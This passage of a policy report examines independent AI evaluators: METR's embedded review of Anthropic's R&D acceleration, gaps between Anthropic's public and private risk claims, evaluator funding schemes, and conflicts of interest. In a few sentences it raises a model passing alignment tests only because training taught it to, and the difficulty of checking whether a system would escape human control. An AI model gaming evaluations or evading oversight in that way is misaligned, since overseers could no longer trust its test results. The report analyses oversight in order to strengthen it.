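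Nine of those eleven weeks came before Anthropic announced employee-like access. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) noted that METR did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could also redact any non-public information, a broader power than the narrow one it announced in October. The report is therefore a better guide to what deep access can achieve than to how the new arrangement will work.

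METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate draws partly on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The index is rising about 1.9 times as fast as it did previously.

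| Question | METR's published answer | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| How fast has Anthropic's index risen since October 2025? | About 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5–2.8) | The scores of released models, but not the full internal data |
| Do other choices in the analysis change the answer? | It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 | Whether the choices are reasonable |
| What if the analysis includes other developers' models? | 1.4 times the earlier rate | Much of it, using public test results |
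| How much of the acceleration is due to AI? | Perhaps 80%, with substantial uncertainty | Little, since this is a judgment that draws on internal evidence |
| Are there obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year? | METR found none | Very little, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks |

Access to unreleased models strengthened the evidence that AI progress had sped up. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, a sceptic could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The newer internal models make that argument much harder to sustain. He also notes that Anthropic had earlier estimated progress at about 1.7 times the old rate, compared with METR's estimate of 1.9.

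METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This clearly improves on the pilot, in which METR flagged only some redactions. But readers still have to trust METR's judgment on the most important evidence. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might read it differently.

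### Comparing a company's public and private claims

METR's access also let it compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote internally. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but thought a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

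The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold near that number. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

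On November 10, five days after METR published both documents, Anthropic stated in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. METR may not have caused this, since Anthropic had already told investors that it might meet the threshold imminently. Anthropic also said it based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Still, outsiders could not have found the discrepancy in the August report by testing Claude, no matter how much they spent on credits.

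METR had worked under tighter terms for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October. It worked only from Anthropic's internal report, under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic neither vetoed nor redacted the review. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one in its February report, the kind of error that reviewers can find from the right documents without working inside the company.

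### Access and evidence

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) states the objection to relying on embedded evaluators in its title and covers how to make the results of such access useful. Cotra (2026) makes the argument more fully in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Auditors in other fields check claims against settled standards, but AI companies do not make structured claims about safety that an outsider can confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. A model may do well on alignment tests because its training taught it to pass them, and an embedded evaluator faces the same uncertainty about this as the company's staff.

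This is a strong objection to asking an embedded evaluator whether a model is safe. It is weaker against narrower questions, such as whether monitoring covered every internal agent or whether a public report matches the private one, because an evaluator with the right records can answer them. Companies could make embedded evaluators more useful by publishing more claims that can be checked this way.

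Redactions remain a problem even for narrow questions. Letting a second evaluator examine the same hidden evidence and publish its own judgment would partly help. So would giving the unredacted report to people who can act on it, as Transluce will. Mowshowitz wanted Congress to obtain METR's full report, by subpoena if necessary. The public still couldn't check the evidence under any of these proposals, but the conclusion would no longer depend on one organisation that needs the company's cooperation.

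### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* looked for public evidence that these evaluations matter. Stephen Casper, the first author of the 2024 paper on black-box access, and three colleagues collected 449 reports from March 2023 to August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluators. The reports contained 1,120 findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety policies, and 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

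Casper and colleagues found no specific and proportionate response from the company to 154 of those 179 findings (86%). A response counted only if the company publicly described a measure, such as a new safeguard, and explicitly linked it to the finding. Governments and other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% would include developers that repaired a flaw without announcing it, and companies have reasons to keep quiet about security repairs, so the share of warnings they ignored could be lower. The finding does show that the public can rarely verify a repair, even when an evaluator has published the problem.

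Embedded evaluators could fill part of this gap, because they can see whether a company made a private change. The study's period ends before the autumn agreements, so it cannot show whether embedded evaluators will do this. Casper and colleagues recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, correcting problems and checking the corrections, like those that regulators use for drugs, energy and finance. For example, an agreement could require the company to respond to each serious finding within 30 days and let the evaluator publish whether the correction worked.

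### What Congress might require

All these arrangements are voluntary. By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law, but all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and developers could no longer refuse them. It would also make developers liable to third parties for harm from their models' unintended actions, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, which would come too late to prevent an incident like the Hugging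 Face attack. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after passage. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, companies could keep choosing their own evaluators, and negotiating what those evaluators may see, until about July 2028.

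## 2025–2026: who should pay evaluators, and how to keep them independent

Whoever pays AI evaluators can influence which risks they study and how bluntly they report their findings, whether they work inside AI companies or test models from outside. The AI Evaluator Forum's September letter ruled out pay that depends on an evaluator's findings, but many kinds of payer could meet that condition.

### What each payer rewards

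Philanthropists and AI companies pay for most assessments today, according to Brundage and colleagues. They list alternatives, including insurers, funding pools run by regulators, industry levies, and business customers in high-stakes sectors. They don't recommend any of these yet, because there is little evidence on how well each would work. The table lists the likely incentives.

| Payer | What it rewards | How it could sway an evaluator |
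|---|---|---|
| The evaluated company | A quick assessment that lets the product ship | The evaluator softens its findings to win the next contract |
| A voluntary industry pool | Work that all the contributors can accept | Large contributors threaten to leave |
| A compulsory levy | Whatever the body that spends the money values | Companies lobby that body |
| Government | National priorities, often security | The evaluator avoids findings that embarrass ministers or scare off an investor |
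| Philanthropy | Work on the risks that donors worry about | The evaluator neglects other risks, or goes easy on a company in which a donor holds shares |
| Insurers | Accurate forecasts of insured losses | The evaluator ignores harms that the policy excludes |

Insurers have the clearest financial reason to want accurate evaluations, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But if a policy pays out at most $1 billion, a disaster costs the insurer the same whether it does $1 billion of damage or $100 billion. The insurer therefore has little reason to pay an evaluator to distinguish between the two, although the difference matters a great deal to the public.

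A levy differs from a voluntary pool mainly in that companies cannot opt out of the levy. In the earlier example of a $200,000 study, each company did best when the other three paid, and a voluntary pool gives companies the same incentive to let others pay. A levy prevents this, but it requires a law.

### What financial auditing shows

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) takes its main warning from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also sold it consulting services and did not act on signs of fraud.

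Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and $27 million from other work for it. The total was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, but the partners who handled the account depended on Enron much more than the firm as a whole did. A large commercial evaluator can therefore still be vulnerable to pressure even if each AI company provides only a small share of its income.

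Koivula and Tlaie add that, according to research on financial auditing, such incentives "systematically bias findings toward management-friendly outcomes", but the evidence is more mixed. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation Between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, found more signs of adjusted earnings at companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant link between fees for these services and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might fail. Both studies compared companies that had chosen their own arrangements with their auditors, so neither can isolate the effect of the fees.

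### Koivula and Tlaie's pooled fund

The plan is modeled on German boiler inspection. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure their boilers. The association grew into the TÜV inspection system. Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to set up the body that inspects them in the same way, before a disaster forces them to.

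Their AI Assessment Fund would work as follows:

1. The Frontier Model Forum brings the founding companies together and provides the first money, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund.
2. Each company contributes a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, for example 0.05%. Philanthropists can add to this.
3. An independent nonprofit runs the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. This is partly meant to ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling their money.
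4. The fund selects the assessors and pays them, so no assessor has a contract with the company it examines.
5. After a set period, an assessor that has worked with only one company hands over to another.

To qualify, assessors would need a record of red teaming and good internal security, and the fund would keep a list of approved methods that could change with the technology. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. Formal accreditation would come later. Koivula and Tlaie hope insurers will eventually charge less to companies that pass credible assessments, but expect this to require laws that make developers liable for harm.

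Choosing an administrator is harder than the plan suggests. Koivula and Tlaie cite the Meridian Institute's management of the AI Safety Fund as a precedent, but the industry's own Forum has since replaced Meridian. A pool therefore needs rules for both choosing and replacing its administrator.

The eligibility rules would favour established evaluators, since a new group has no record to show. Rotating assessors is also difficult because the field is so small. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues put METR's staff at roughly 21 to 50 and Apollo's at 15 to 20, and guessed that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on such evaluations. A company that had to change its assessor might find only one or two others able to do the same work, and the new assessor would spend its first weeks learning systems the previous one already knew.

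The fund also has no power over access. It could choose an assessor that a company dislikes, but the company would still decide what that assessor could see.

### How much money the fund would raise

In 2025, Koivula and Tlaie put leading companies' capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion. Each company would pay 0.05% of that, or about $10 million to $50 million, which they compared to the average audit fee of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American businesses.

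Spending has since risen sharply. The table applies the same rate to the forecasts that three companies gave investors early in 2026.

| | Capital spending | Contribution at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the 2025 range | $19 billion | $9.5 million |
| Top of the 2025 range | $100 billion | $50 million |
| Meta, 2026 | $115–135 billion | $57.5–67.5 million |
| Alphabet (Google), 2026 | $175–185 billion | $87.5–92.5 million |
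| Amazon, 2026 | About $200 billion | About $100 million |

The three 2026 contributions total about $250 million, more than twice the £66 million a year that Brundage and colleagues report for the UK AI Security Institute. These contributions are upper limits, because the forecasts include spending unrelated to general-purpose AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. If only half of Amazon's spending counted, Amazon would pay $50 million.

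Capital spending is also a poor way to divide the bill. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power, so the cloud companies that own the machines record the capital spending. Amazon could pay the charge on computers that Anthropic uses to train Claude, while Anthropic paid little. The fund's income would also fall if the building boom ended, even though the models would still need testing. A charge based on the computing power each developer uses for AI, rented or owned, would better match the risk the fund is meant to assess.

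### A randomised trial of auditors' incentives

The best evidence on whether a pool keeps auditors honest comes from a trial in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to have regular environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

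The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. They checked the accuracy of the auditors' reports by having independent teams measure pollution at the same plants.

| | Old system | Reformed system | Koivula and Tlaie's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The trial, at random | The fund |
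| Who pays | The plant | A central pool, at a fixed rate | The fund |
| Repeat measurements | Not part of the audit | A second team rechecks a random sample | None specified |
| Pay for accuracy | No | Yes, in the second year | None specified |

Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a moderate fall compared with the usual variation among plants, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

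This is strong evidence that auditors' incentives affect both their reports and the behaviour of the firms they audit. It doesn't show that a pool alone would work, because the reform also changed how auditors were chosen and how their work was checked. Perhaps most of the improvement came from auditors knowing that someone might repeat their measurements. Koivula and Tlaie's plan includes the pool but no routine repeat tests, although it calls for the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks important work.

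A fund could add such tests fairly cheaply. If an evaluator reports 50 findings and has softened five of them, a second team that rechecks 10 at random has a 69% chance of picking at least one of the five. The second team would need the same access as the first, which a company might refuse.

AI evaluators also lack some things that made the trial possible. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and instruments to measure it, so a false report was easy to define. A second team of AI evaluators can repeat a count of how often a model refuses dangerous requests, but it would have much more trouble checking a judgment that the model is unlikely to deceive its developer, because two honest teams might disagree.

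### How evaluators are paid now

METR relies mainly on donations. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made by their employees or at their direction. Its donors include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on the risk of losing control of AI systems.

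METR's rule on donations from AI companies' employees used to be looser. In an undated fundraising note, its founder, Beth Barnes, said that METR was open to such donations if the donors were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. She acknowledged that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Companies also gave METR free use of their models, sometimes for research unconnected to any particular evaluation, and still do.

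Refusing this money makes hiring harder. Barnes wrote that METR must recruit people who might otherwise work at AI companies, where salaries were rising steeply, and that fundraising limited how many it could hire. Free tokens are harder to replace than money, because only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model. OpenAI's $400,000 in credits for the Hugging Face investigation saved METR a large bill but did not cover staff salaries.

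Transluce has a more permissive policy, under which it may accept payment for evaluations if it discloses this. By November 2026 it had carried out no paid evaluations. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its revenue in 2025 came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing from the companies themselves.

Losing those donors would have cost Transluce more than a third of its 2025 income. The share from people with AI wealth may be higher than 38%, because the policy counts only donors who worked for a developer when they gave, not those who had already left. The donations could also influence Transluce's work in a developer's favor or against it. Transluce is now assessing OpenAI's alignment tests, and the larger group of donors works for OpenAI's main rival.

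Other evaluators take payment from the developers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offered every outside assessor money, API credits or both, and that some declined. OpenAI never made payment depend on the results, but an assessor that wants more work from the company still has a reason to please it. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published also required assessors to get its written approval before publishing their research, and to keep the terms of the contract confidential.

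Anthropic has gone further by paying Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, an average of at least $200 million a year each. Under Koivula and Tlaie's formula, a company would need annual capital spending of $400 billion before it paid $200 million a year.

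Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better than paying its evaluator itself, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but the people it assigns to Anthropic may depend on the account, as Andersen's partners depended on Enron. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it benefits when they trust the models.

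The defence contractor Booz Allen also evaluates AI systems for clients. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading companies, and firms like Booz Allen may appeal to them. But the article also quotes Eric Syphard, Booz Allen's head of AI, as saying that many evaluations focus on performance and leave out questions such as how often a model writes insecure code. Hiring a firm with no ties to AI companies would not fix this if the firm used the same tests.

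Government institutes don't need fees from the companies they test. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff, while its American counterpart has far fewer resources. Government institutes can still lose access to models, because British testing before release depends on voluntary agreements.

### Bak-Coleman's criticism

Disclosing each payment may not reveal a broader problem. In late November the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that the 12 member organisations of the AI Evaluator Forum are too closely connected to the industry. In his account, billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that set up evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Much of the charitable money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has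 long treated AI as a possible threat to humanity.

One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a member of the Forum. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. METR lists Longview's pooled funds among its donors.

Bak-Coleman is less interested in individuals' motives than in whether the public would trust such an arrangement. He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that assessed oil companies. He also applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in the assessment.

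**Shared funders.** The claim fits Transluce better than METR, whose ban on employees' donations removes the most direct link. But the ban does not cover wealthy investors or former executives. For example, Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, set up the foundation Schmidt Sciences, and METR assessed Google in its pilot this year. A large gift from such a foundation is the kind of tie that Bak-Coleman thinks would reduce trust, though it is not evidence that the foundation influenced the assessment.

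The evidence on staff is stronger. Curi reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR, and that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face attack was married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined the board after the investigation ended. That timing resolves the concern about the investigation, but METR has since agreed to assess OpenAI's largest training run, and a spouse on the board is relevant to that work.

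METR has been open about some of these ties. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quoted its statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees. METR also works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties would often have to withdraw from an audit. The usual defence, that the field is small and that people who have built frontier models are the best qualified to test them, explains why the ties exist but does not make them harmless.

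**Shared outlook** is the hardest part to test, partly because it is unclear which way it would push the findings. Evaluators who fear that AI could escape human control have a reason to report such dangers, not hide them. A shared outlook seems more likely to affect what evaluators choose to study. OpenAI's embedded assessors started with alignment and safeguards, but someone more worried about discrimination or medical advice might have started elsewhere.

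METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that evaluators write what the companies want. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR also disagreed with Anthropic over the warning threshold in November. But a company can tolerate criticism of its reasoning more easily than a finding that it should stop using a model, and METR has not yet had to publish such a finding about Anthropic.

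A better test would give the same confidential records to evaluators with different funders. For example, Anthropic could have METR, which is funded by donations, and Accenture, which Anthropic pays, judge the same claim separately. One disagreement would mean little, but if Accenture gave the more favourable judgement in most of 20 such cases, its payment would be a plausible reason. Differences in expertise could also explain the pattern.

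### Gaps in the evaluators' own rules

People involved with the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman by pointing him to AEF-1. On December 3, Bak-Coleman (2026) objected in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's 19 pages ignore most of what other fields have learned about conflicts of interest.

His clearest example is a question in the AEF-1 checklist about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. The question does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or job offers. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors to disclose relevant interests from the previous 48 months.

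He found three cases in which the difference mattered:

- One evaluator on METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic was discussing a job there, but the checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment.
- A METR researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on the pilot report that covered OpenAI. The report's checklist does not mention the earlier job.
- A co-author of a Transluce report that tested GPT-4o had previously been a consultant to OpenAI and a contributor to that model's system card.

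In the first case, METR itself disclosed the job talks, which is how Bak-Coleman knew of them. The answer "No" was accurate, since the evaluator did not yet work for Anthropic. AEF-1 has a general rule requiring evaluators to disclose relevant conflicts, and a conscientious evaluator would mention a job offer under it. The checklist matters for less conscientious evaluators, because a general duty is easier to overlook than a direct question. These cases show gaps in the standard, but they do not show that any of the three people changed a finding.

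AEF-1 also forbids developers from financially controlling the evaluators of their models, but does not expressly forbid a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI's models. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not prohibit the assessments. Bak-Coleman notes that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

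Evaluators could adopt a rule from medicine that would let them keep drawing on experts with company ties. The American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology allow experts with ties to a relevant company, including a competitor, to join a panel's discussion but not to vote on the affected recommendations. Similarly, a former OpenAI engineer could explain the company's monitoring records to an evaluation team while colleagues without such ties wrote the conclusions. Transluce already bars staff who work for a developer, or have a significant financial interest in it, from evaluating its models.

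Brundage and colleagues would go further by requiring a waiting period when people move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. A long wait would exclude needed people from a field of a few hundred specialists, many of whom learned their skills at the companies. Requiring specialists to disclose their last four years of employment would exclude nobody. A short ban on evaluators taking jobs at companies they have just evaluated would address the case where a job looks most like a reward for a favorable evaluation.

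None of these rules addresses evaluators' fear of losing access, which Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 cannot remove. Brundage and colleagues observe that other kinds of auditing reduce this fear with mandatory audits, standard terms and a regulator. A pooled fund would need similar backing, because if a company could turn away the fund's chosen assessor, the fund could in practice choose only assessors the company would admit.
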